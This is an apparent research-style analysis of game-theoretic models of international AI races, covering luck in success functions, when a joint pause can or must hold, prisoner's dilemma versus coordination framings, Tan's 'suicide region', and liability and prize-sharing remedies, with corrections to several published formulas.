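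They solve the race for the same three information settings. When neither state knows any capability, both choose

s = µ/(2eG), or 1 if that is smaller,

where G lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the reward for cutting corners survives the luck. For capabilities spread evenly over the range, their expression for G works out to (2σ/µ) ln cosh(µ/(2σ)), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Without luck, G is 1 and full safety requires µ ≥ 2e, as before. Luck lowers G and so relaxes the condition. At µ = 1.9 and e = 1, the original model gave a safety level of 0.95, but with σ = 0.1 both states choose full safety.

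Safety still rises with a state's own capability when information is private, and still depends on the gap between states' capabilities when information is public. The public case has no simple formula, so Emery-Xu and colleagues compute it numerically.

They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. With no information or private information, they report that risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is already zero. With public information, they find only that risk is higher at the extreme of high decisiveness than at the extreme of low decisiveness, and it need not rise steadily in between. In their simulations, it falls slightly once m passes about 20.

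The history of the atomic bomb is one of their illustrations. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer how to build one, and the United States later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so either greater rivalry or greater decisiveness could explain the increased haste.

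### Does luck make public information safer?

In the original model, µ and e determine whether public or private information is more dangerous. When luck also affects who wins, decisiveness matters too. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information above m = 6 (σ of about 0.17) and safer below it.

In this version, the higher score no longer guarantees a win. When a tiny lead decides the race, two states that can see they are level have a strong incentive to cut their precautions. Luck weakens that incentive most in close races, so when capabilities are public, safety in those races recovers quickly as σ rises. A state that knows only its own capability can't tell that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it therefore changes its behaviour more slowly as luck matters more, and that private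 information ends up riskier than public information.

The argument is plausible, but the paper's private-information formula doesn't match its model. As µ shrinks towards zero, the two states' capabilities become equal and there is nothing left to learn, so all three settings should give the same safety level. The no-information formula and the public-information equations both give 2σ/e, as derived above for equal developers. At e = 1 that is 2σ, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39σ. That formula treats luck as part of the rival's capability, which the rival knows when it chooses its safety level, whereas in the logistic form luck arrives after both states have chosen.

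Solving the private-information race numerically with luck in the right place gives lower risks. The table shows the joint risk at µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9:

| Amount of luck | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved numerically | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 (m = 5) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| σ = 0.1 (m = 10) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| None (highest score wins) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

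With the published formula, whether private or public information is more dangerous changes between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. With the numerical solution, public information is more dangerous at both values, and the difference disappears only when there is no luck. In this example, the earlier finding that sharing information about capabilities adds danger still holds with luck. The order can still switch at other parameter values, as it did without luck when µ and e were both 0.5.

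The finding about decisiveness is better supported, because the no-information formula passes the check and risk also rises with decisiveness in the corrected private column.

### What to state and what to vary

A modeller should define a unit of capability before giving a value for σ. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, one unit is the gain from dropping all precautions, so σ = 0.1 describes a race in which luck is small compared with that gain. In a model with different units, the same value could describe a race decided almost entirely by luck. The exponent m in the ratio form has no units, but how much an extra unit of capability raises a developer's chance of winning still depends on how capable the developers are.

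Reporting the slope at a tie makes different functions comparable. For two developers at 0.5, the ratio form with m = 5 and the logistic form with σ = 0.1 both have a slope of 2.5, which is why the leader's chances of winning at 0.6 against 0.5 were so similar, 0.71 and 0.73. The laggard's chances differ much more in relative terms when the gap is wide. If the leader has 1.0 and the laggard 0.5, the laggard wins 3% of the time under the ratio form and 0.7% under the logistic form. A threshold for a distant laggard's decision to race could therefore differ greatly between the two forms, so it is worth computing with both.

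Modelers need to test a range of values for decisiveness, because testing only one can hide a threshold. In the no-information column above, risk reaches zero at about σ = 0.21. Someone who tried only σ = 0.2 would conclude the race was almost safe and miss the 11% risk at σ = 0.1.

The modeller should also specify when luck is determined and who observes it, since a developer that learns of its bad luck before choosing its precautions will behave differently from one that learns afterwards. Two limiting cases are easy to check. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the results should approach those of a model in which the highest score always wins. As the developers become identical, it should make no difference who knows whose capability.

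## Telling apart when a joint pause can hold and when it must

Roussel and colleagues dispute the argument, often made by opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence, that no state would keep to one because each gains by racing whatever the other does. In their model, two states race or pause under the logistic success function, and both may choose to pause if they would lose enough in a disaster. For the same two states, the loss at which each would pause regardless of the other can be almost five times the loss at which a joint pause becomes possible.

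A state's safety level is again 1 if it pauses and s = 0.85 if it races. As in the careful-or-hasty example, a safe win is worth 1 to a state and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W. But a disaster is now worth −C to both states instead of 0. In the main case W = 1, so a rival's safe win is worth 0. If C = 3, a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

Racing adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to a state's effective capability. At σ = 0.1, this multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5, so if only one of two equally capable states races, it wins 82% of the time.

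Two equal states are in the same position as the developers in that example, with d = 0.15 and q = 0.82. Letting the loss from a disaster exceed the gain from a win changes only the scale, because the states' choices depend on W and C only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is the rivalry parameter e of the earlier model. For example, W = 1 and C = 9 give e = 0.1. Roussel and colleagues add a capability gap to the careful-or-hasty example.

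### Deriving the four thresholds

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, P⁺ its chance when it alone races, and P⁻ its chance when it alone pauses.

Suppose the rival pauses. A state that also pauses expects

1 − W(1 − P),

because it falls short of a safe win by W whenever it loses. A state that races expects

1 − W(1 − P⁺) − P⁺(1 − s)(1 + C).

It loses less often, but each of its wins now has a probability 1 − s of ending in disaster, which is 1 + C worse than a safe win. Pausing is therefore a best response when

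P⁺(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(P⁺ − P).

Under the logistic form, 1 − P/P⁺ equals (1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ and e is here the base of natural logarithms. Dividing both sides by P⁺(1 − s) gives

1 + C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s).

Now suppose the rival races. Pausing lowers the state's chance of winning from P to P⁻. Each extra loss costs W only if the rival's win is safe, so the expected cost is sW(P − P⁻). In return, the wins that remain are certain to be safe, which is worth P⁻(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is a best response when the benefit is at least as large as the cost, or

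1 + C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1) / (1 − s).

The paper's appendix has a stray symbol in one intermediate line and a wrong factor in another, but its final formulas are correct.

Both conditions contain 1 − P, which is the rival's chance of winning when the two states make the same choice. It is larger for the laggard, so the laggard needs a costlier disaster before it will pause. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are:

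| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, Δ = 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.1 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

At a gap of 0.1, racing while the other side pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, but the leader's only from 73% to 92%. The laggard therefore gains more from racing, and because it still wins less often, it is less likely to cause the disaster itself. The negative entry means a leader 0.2 ahead of a pausing rival would pause even if a disaster were no worse than losing.

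In the model, a joint pause becomes stable once it gives each state at least as much as racing against a pausing rival would. For two equal states, this happens at C = 1.59, where both options yield 0.50. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, instead attributes a moratorium's stability to the expected payoff of racing turning negative. But at C = 5, joint racing gives each state −0.33 and is still an equilibrium, because a state that paused alone would get −0.43.

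### Possible, certain and dominant

With a gap of 0.1, racing is dominant for both states when C is below 0.39. When C is between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but racing is still dominant for the laggard, so both race.

A joint pause becomes an equilibrium at C = 2.79, but joint racing also remains an equilibrium up to 4.31. Above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause if the leader pauses, so a joint pause is the only equilibrium. The laggard would still race against a racing leader until C passes 13.42, above which it prefers to pause whatever the leader does.

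A joint pause can therefore hold from 2.79 and must hold above 4.31, in the sense that the model has no other equilibrium there. A reader who thinks a pause requires 13.42 will be far too pessimistic, but it is also too optimistic to assume that racing stops at 2.79.

Between 4.31 and 13.42, the outcome also depends on what the laggard knows. The laggard pauses because it can work out that the leader will pause. If it wrongly thinks the leader cares little about disaster, it may expect the leader to race and so race too. If each state knows only its own payoffs, 13.42 is the safer figure to quote.

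Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint "the rational choice for each state". At C = 3.5 this would be only partly right, because matching the other state's choice is rational whether that choice is restraint or racing.

### The four regions

Roussel and colleagues divide the combinations of C and Δ into four "worlds", according to which outcomes are stable:

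| Region | Equilibrium | Range of C at Δ = 0.1 | Range of C at Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 2.79 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 2.79 to 4.31 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | None | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 4.31 | Above 3.56 |

The Preemption region includes the prisoner's dilemma but is wider. At Δ = 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only below C = 0.39, where racing is the dominant strategy for both players. In the rest of the region, the leader races only because it expects the laggard to race.

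Their description of Trust, that both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, is less helpful because it fits every region in this model. Racing together always leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged and adds a 15% risk of disaster. Trust differs from the other regions because neither state wants to break a joint pause or be the only one pausing.

Subversion requires a wide gap. The leader must be willing to pause against a racing laggard while the laggard is still unwilling to pause against a pausing leader. In terms of the thresholds, the leader's figure for a racing rival must be below the laggard's figure for a pausing one:

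s(e^B − 1)(1 − P) < (1 − e^(−B))P,

where P is now the leader's chance. Dividing by 1 − e^(−B) leaves s·e^B on the left, and P/(1 − P) is e^(Δ/σ), so the condition becomes

Δ > (1 − s) + σ ln s.

With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.15 − 0.016, or about 0.134, so the leader has to be ahead by nearly the full 0.15 that a laggard gains by racing. At a gap of 0.2, a laggard that races against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader tolerates this because it still wins most of the time, and its wins are safe.

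As the gap widens from zero, the cost at which a joint pause can hold rises from 1.59, while the cost at which it must hold falls from 8.86. The two meet at a gap of 0.134, where C is about 3.10. Past that point, a joint pause is the only equilibrium whenever it is an equilibrium at all, so there is no longer a danger of two states racing only because each expects the other to. A wider gap also makes a pause harder to start.

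Even without knowing the gap, we can say that a joint pause is an equilibrium if the cost is above 4.18, because the laggard's threshold against a pausing leader never exceeds that figure. If the cost is above 8.86, a joint pause is the only equilibrium, whatever the gap.

### How confident each state must be

Inside the Trust region, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes restraint conditional on "sufficient confidence" that the other side is also constrained, and the model gives the minimum level of confidence needed.

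For two equal states at C = 2, a state that pauses instead of racing gains 0.05 if its rival also pauses and loses 0.19 if its rival races. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if the state is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause. At C = 5 the gain is 0.42 and the loss is 0.11, so the state need only be 20% sure. The required confidence falls from 100% at the lower threshold to zero at the upper one. A joint pause that has only just become an equilibrium is therefore of little practical use, because even slight doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice.

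When there is a gap between the two states, they need different amounts of assurance. At Δ = 0.1 and C = 3.5, the leader should pause if it sees at least a 10% chance that the laggard will, but the laggard needs to see at least a 63% chance that the leader will. Inspections that reassure the laggard would do more to support a pause here than inspections that reassure the leader. This runs against the usual worry in the leading country that the other side will cheat.

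### What counts as a pause

Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their formula, one state still wins when both pause, and its win is certain to be safe. The joint pause is in effect a race run with perfect precautions. That may be a suitable model of an agreement to build carefully, but not of a moratorium under which nobody builds anything.

Suppose instead that a pausing state really stops. If both stop, each keeps the status quo, valued here at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. A state that races alone is now sure to win and has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. A joint pause becomes an equilibrium at C = 2.33 rather than at 1.59, the threshold for equal states.

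The larger change is that the upper threshold disappears. If the rival races and this state stops, the rival wins and this state expects −0.15C. If both race and are equally matched, this state expects 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is better by 0.425 however bad the disaster is, so joint racing is always an equilibrium and a joint pause never has to hold. Stopping altogether does not make disaster less likely, whereas a state that pauses alone in the original model still wins sometimes and so lowers the risk.

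This may be the most important assumption in the paper. The Safe Harmony region exists only because a careful state can still win.

Roussel and colleagues also misinterpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that this uncertainty encourages a pause. In the logistic function, σ is only noise about which state wins. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds.

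Let f be the probability that the technology is possible, and suppose that racing and pausing have the same payoff if it isn't. Then f multiplies every difference in expected payoff between the two choices, so the thresholds don't change. Doubt would favour a pause only if racing had a cost even when the technology is impossible, such as money spent on a failed project.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

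Those who argue that no state would keep to a moratorium treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement fails unless something punishes cheating. Others see a coordination game (some call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt), in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. For an agreement to work, each side then only needs to be confident that the other will comply.

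In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a condition that separates cases where a joint pause can hold from cases where it must. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A baseline country facing an accelerated one comes first with probability x, which is below ½. If either country accelerates, each country's expected payoff falls by c.

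Against a baseline rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game when c is larger. With the same advantage from haste as Roussel and colleagues assume for equal states (x = 0.18), and with A − B = 1, the switch comes at c = 0.32.

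If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss c whatever it does, so its best response is to accelerate too and gain from the speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys. In the RAND model, the size does matter when the rival holds back, but no value of c makes joint restraint the only equilibrium. Joint restraint could be the only equilibrium only if care made a country more likely to come first, or if second place were worth more than first.

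Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a coordination game. They start from the assumptions of those who want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that powerful would also be a mortal threat if it escaped control, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. States that care above all about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if they expect others to.

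Katzke and Futerman's payoff table doesn't match this argument. It gives 2 to a player that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone, which makes cooperation dominant. The stag hunt in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* has these two payoffs reversed. Swapping them, while keeping 10 each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection, gives the game that Katzke and Futerman's text describes. A player should then cooperate if it puts the probability that the other will cooperate at 1/9 or more.

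The required confidence depends on how much a player loses by cooperating alone, compared with how much it gains by not breaking a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be "far from perfect" because the cooperative outcome is so much better than the race, but the size of that difference doesn't determine the required confidence. For example, subtracting 100 from both payoffs that a player can get when its rival defects makes the gap between the two equilibria much larger, but the required confidence is still one-ninth.

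One of their own examples requires far more confidence. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It regards a Chinese victory and a loss of control as equally bad. They conclude that a state concerned only with survival would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

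An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler model. Winning with a controlled system is worth 1 and losing to one is worth −1. A loss of control is worth −k to both, and nothing changes if neither side builds. The winner loses control with probability p. Building alone is then worth (1 − p) − pk, and a joint pause is an equilibrium when this is zero or less, or

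p ≥ 1/(1 + k).

A 10% risk is enough if a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

At p = 0.15 the condition requires k to be at least 5.67. This scale and the one used by Roussel and colleagues have different zeros, so the 5.67 cannot be compared directly with their 1.59. On the scale where losing is worth 0 and winning 1, the 5.67 becomes C = 2.33, the same as the threshold for a pause that stops work. The essay's model also has no upper threshold, because building is the best reply to building at any p below 1.

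The essay quotes two writers who make the case for a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be very unstable, because breaking out of it would be easy and a state a few months behind might stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can own them without firing them, and a victim can fire back. He said a country could not retaliate if a rival secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it. He concluded that the deterrence argument fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

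The essay is right that 50% is the threshold only if disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, and someone who fears extinction will think disaster is much worse than that. The essay also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race is, because nobody loses when both sides pause.

Ash's worry about secrecy still matters, however, because each side needs to be confident that the other will pause. In the essay's model, a side should pause only if that confidence is at least (1 − p)/(pk). At p = 10% and k = 9, the point where a pause first becomes an equilibrium, the required confidence is 100%. At k = 18 it is 50%, or 67% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. Fear of losing can therefore wreck an agreement, even though it can't turn this coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

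The two camps disagree more about numbers than about logic. The RAND report, despite its title, gives a condition under which the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other, but adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that the pro-racing view describes a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs, on the grounds that racing adds risk, its rewards may be smaller than they look, and it makes the opponent more likely to race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer.

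Even if states believe the winner takes everything, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if they also think disaster is unlikely or mild enough to make racing dominant. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That belief corresponds to W = 1, the value Roussel and colleagues use in their main case, where all four regions exist. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which would fit a lower W. A state's thresholds depend only on its own W, so at a gap of 0.1, a laggard with W = 0.5 would join a pause once C reaches 0.89, instead of the 2.79 needed at W = 1.

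Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost of disaster is rising. But these signs don't show whether any government's C is above 2.79, and the researchers themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

### If the game lasts more than one round

*why i think pause is impossible*, a 2026 forum post, argues that every call for a coordinated pause relies on the folk theorem, the result that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. It claims that superintelligence ends the game for good, so nobody could punish cheating afterward.

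In a coordination game this objection misses, because a pause there needs no threat. A state that expects its rival to pause does worse by racing even if the game is played only once. In a prisoner's dilemma the objection has some force, and Abraham and colleagues show how much. In their repeated version, each round passes without AGI with probability p (a different p from the essay's), and AGI ends the game. Suppose that both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the returns before AGI are the same whatever the countries choose, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

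c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The factor 1 − p appears because a cheater has a head start for only one round. With A − B = 10 and x = 0.2, c must exceed 3 in a single-round game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, c must exceed only 0.3 in the repeated game. The threat works even though the game will eventually end, as long as it probably won't end before the rival can respond.

Returns before AGI can also weaken a pause. Suppose that countries can't respond to each other and must keep one strategy throughout. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium when

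(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(r − t),

where r is the return per round when both hold back and t is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Let c exceed the gain from speed by 1, so that a single round would be a coordination game, and let p be 0.9. Joint restraint still fails if accelerating alone earns over 0.11 more per round. Commercial profits from faster development could thus undo a pause that fear of disaster would otherwise support.

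Abraham and colleagues say that in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. When countries earn returns before AGI, this claim needs an extra assumption, because a country that earned enough by staying at baseline while its rival accelerated would stay there.

The length of a round represents the time a rival needs to notice cheating and react. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for pacing the frontier, which means slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of such a slowdown, a longer delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible lets it build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the pace more attractive.

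## Deciding how a shared disaster enters the payoffs

In several of the models above, a joint pause can hold once a disaster is severe enough. Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025) set out to explain why the United States and China were speeding up work on AGI even though they acknowledged that it could end in catastrophe. His revision of May 2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when a developer deploys, so a worse disaster doesn't deter racing. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival does when a developer holds back.

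### How the cost cancels

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI at any moment. The first to do so pays a cost I and ends the game. With probability p its system causes a disaster that costs each state D. Otherwise the technology is worth V, of which the second state receives a share S and the first keeps the rest. Going first is then worth

(1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I,

and coming second is worth

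S(1 − p)V − pD.

A developer is indifferent between the two when these are equal. The term pD stands on both sides and drops out, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. Above it, each developer would rather be first than second. A more likely disaster raises the threshold somewhat, because a disaster also destroys the prize. The harm from the disaster, D, does not affect the threshold.

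A second threshold, the survival threshold, marks where going first has positive expected value:

V = (I + pD) / ((1 − S)(1 − p)).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where developers deploy at an expected loss. If S = 0, p = 0.1 and I = 0.9, the preemption threshold is 1 for any D, and the survival threshold is 1 + D/9. The region runs from 1 to 2 when D = 9 and from 1 to 11 when D = 90. With the larger D, more deployments lose on average, but there is no more racing, because developers deploy from V = 1 in both cases.

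(Tan's printed condition for the region to exist is wrong. The two thresholds give D > IS/((1 − 2S)p), which any positive D satisfies when the second state gets nothing.)

Deploying at a loss can be rational because the loss is relative to a world in which nobody deploys. Suppose D = 9 and both developers expect V to rise past 2 eventually. A developer that deploys just before then loses almost nothing, while the other expects to lose 0.9. Each therefore wants to deploy slightly before the other, which makes the deployment date earlier. The same reasoning applies again until V at that date is only 1, where deploying first and deploying second are equally bad and both developers expect to lose 0.9.

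Tan writes of "the certain doom of the follower", but in his model the follower is exactly as likely to escape disaster as the leader and only misses out on the prize.

### The danger that going first adds

To see what the cancellation depends on, let S = 0 and suppose that if a developer waits, its rival deploys with probability r and then causes a disaster with probability p′. If the rival doesn't deploy either, nothing happens. The gain from going first is

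(1 − p)V − I − (p − rp′)D.

The last bracket is the amount by which going first raises the probability of disaster. A worse disaster deters a developer in proportion to this increase, regardless of the total probability of disaster.

In Tan's case r = 1 and p′ = p, so the bracket is zero. Now take p = p′ = 0.1, V = 1 and I = 0. If the rival would never deploy, going first is better as long as D is below 9. The limit rises to 18 if the rival is 50% likely to deploy, and to 90 if it is 90% likely. Going first is better for every value of D only if the rival is certain to deploy. A developer that is 90% sure its rival will deploy should therefore still hold back if it thinks extinction is more than 90 times as bad as victory is good.

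Adding rivals raises r towards 1. If each of four rivals would independently deploy with probability one half, the probability that at least one deploys is 94%, and the limit on D rises to 144. A race with many rivals can therefore come close to Tan's result even when no single rival is certain to deploy.

The rival must also deploy immediately. Tan assumes that research makes deployment safer over time, so p falls with delay. If the danger halves every year and the rival would wait a year, p′ is 0.05, and going first stops being worthwhile at D = 18 even though the rival is certain to deploy. Tan compares first and second place at a single moment, which leaves out the safety gained by waiting. Only the argument about going slightly before the other rules out such a delay, and it assumes developers can deploy at any instant.

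Finally, a model can assume that only the first system can cause a disaster. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essay's author notes that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause one, a joint pause becomes the only equilibrium over a range of high risks. If each system carries an independent 10% risk and a rival is sure to deploy, deploying as well raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 19%, so D affects the decision again.

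Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where he finds that the threshold for a first strike does rise with D. His formula is the same as the survival threshold because he values waiting at zero, which assumes that a state that doesn't strike isn't struck (r = 0). The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* draws the same contrast for general readers and attributes it to the enormous advantage of being first, but the prize doesn't affect whether D cancels. D would also cancel for a nuclear state that expected the same war whether or not it struck first, so the war's harm wouldn't deter it from striking.

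### What the pause models assume about the rival

Suppose two developers are in the suicide region and each chooses once whether to go or hold back. If the rival holds back, the best response is to hold back too, because going first has a negative payoff by the definition of the region. If the rival goes, it is better to go too, assuming a coin toss decides who is first and only the first pays I. Both developers going and both holding back are therefore equilibria. For a single choice, Tan's suicide region is the range in which a joint pause can hold but need not, and a larger D widens it by making a pause easier to support.

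Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. He argues that they study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". But their disaster cost also cancels against an accelerating rival. Against a baseline rival, p′ is zero, which has the same effect on D as r = 0.

Even once a race is under way, though, a developer may still be able to influence its rival or find out that the rival is stuck, so being mid-race does not settle how disaster enters the payoffs. Tan himself expects a developer to go back to weighing the full cost of disaster if monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. He also expects a sprint near the end, when a laggard sees that the leader is about to deploy. He doubts that voluntary pauses can work, arguing that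 they leave the payoffs unchanged. In the one-choice game, however, a pause can work without changing the payoffs. With the numbers above and D = 18, it has to bring each side's estimate of r below one half.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win, so the cost of disaster affects its choice even when its rival is certain to race. If the two states are equal and one pauses while the other races, the risk of disaster falls from 15% to about 12%.

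The cancellation appears as a special case in a model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which separates a country's value of survival, Y, from the value of strategic control, Z. Let p₁ be the probability of disaster if one country advances and p₂ the probability if both do. When the rival is advancing, a country prefers to advance too if

(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y,

where χ is its share of control in a contested race and c − d is the extra cost of developing instead of waiting. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, Y drops out, just as D does for Tan. With Gan's illustrative values (p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.4, Z = 4, χ = 0.5 and c − d = 0.6), the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2Y. A country that valued survival at more than 3 would therefore wait even while its rival advanced. Gan sets Y to 1, and says that no evidence guides the choice.

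The added danger is far larger in Gan's simulation of rapid AI progress. The probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year while continuing safety research, and 27% if both pause, so almost all of the benefit comes from the leader's own restraint. These are scenario figures, and they assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If each country's programme instead runs to completion, the risk after a two-year pause by both is 79%, compared with 7% under the first assumption.

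### When a worse disaster is a reason to race

If the rival's system is more dangerous, rp′ can exceed p, in which case a higher D increases the gain from going first. With p = 0.1 and p′ = 0.3, this happens when the rival's chance of deploying is above one-third. This is the "better us than them" argument for racing. Tan calls the added incentive the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

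With r = 1 the premium is (p′ − p)D, and the preemption threshold falls to

V = (I − (p′ − p)D) / (1 − p).

At I = 0.9, this reaches zero when D is 4.5. A developer that feared a worse disaster would deploy a technology of no value to itself, only to keep the rival's system from coming first.

Fear of disaster favours racing only if a developer thinks its rival is likely enough to deploy. A developer that puts its own system's risk at 10% and its rival's at 11% must be at least 91% sure that the rival would deploy. Two developers that each think their own system is the safer one also cannot both be right. If each puts its own risk at 10% and the other's at 30%, but both systems really carry a 20% risk, both will race for the sake of safety and the world will face a 20% risk.

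Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race by itself and could speed it up. This follows if the warning changes only D and each side is still certain the other will deploy. But a warning that frightened both governments could also lower r, because each would have more reason to expect the other to hold back.

### Making the first developer liable

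Tan's first remedy is to charge the first developer something that the second does not pay. A regulator would make it post money before deploying, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, because nobody could collect after an extinction. If the developer forfeits an amount B when its system proves unsafe, the preemption threshold with S = 0 becomes

V = (I + pB) / (1 − p).

Tan compares this threshold with that of a planner who counts the harm to both developers and deploys once V reaches (I + 2pD)/(1 − p). The two thresholds are equal when B = 2D, which he calls the double liability rule. In the example with p = 0.1, I = 0.9 and D = 9, the preemption threshold is 1 without liability, the survival threshold is 2 and the planner's threshold is 3. A liability of 9 raises the preemption threshold to 2, and a liability of 18 raises it to 3.

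Tan says that eliminating the suicide region takes a liability of 2D, but D is enough to raise the preemption threshold to the original survival threshold. Both statements treat the forfeited money as a transfer, not a loss to the world. The developer itself still takes a loss at the preemption threshold, however large the liability, because first place there is always worth the same as second, which is −0.9 in this example.

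The formula also differs from the scheme in Tan's text, where a developer that deploys without independent safety certification forfeits the money whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule 2pD would be enough, or 1.8 instead of 18 in the example. The difference matters because Tan concedes that no company or state could post 2D if D is the loss from global ruin. He recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive, and notes that a smaller liability still delays deployment.

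It is harder to say who would hold the money, since the developers in the model are sovereign states. Binding only one of them would help in theory. If one state faces a liability of 18 and so will not deploy before V = 3, the other has no reason to deploy at a loss and can wait until V is at least 2. But the first state would then be giving up the prize, so it is unlikely to volunteer.

### Sharing the prize

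Tan's other remedy raises S, the second developer's share. The preemption threshold reaches the planner's when

S = pD / (I + 2pD),

which is one-third in the same example. At this share the suicide region closes as well. Both developers expect exactly zero at the threshold, where without sharing they would each expect to lose 0.9. Sharing compensates the developer left behind, which liability does not do.

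The required share rises with D, reaching about 48% at D = 90, but never exceeds one half. But if going first carries no penalty, any share below one half leaves the preemption threshold at zero, so only an equal split removes the incentive to go first.

Under the windfall clause of Bova and colleagues, the winner gives money to outside causes instead of to the rival. The pledge affects how careful developers are but not when they deploy. If the winner gives away everything, effective rivalry is zero and all developers choose full safety.

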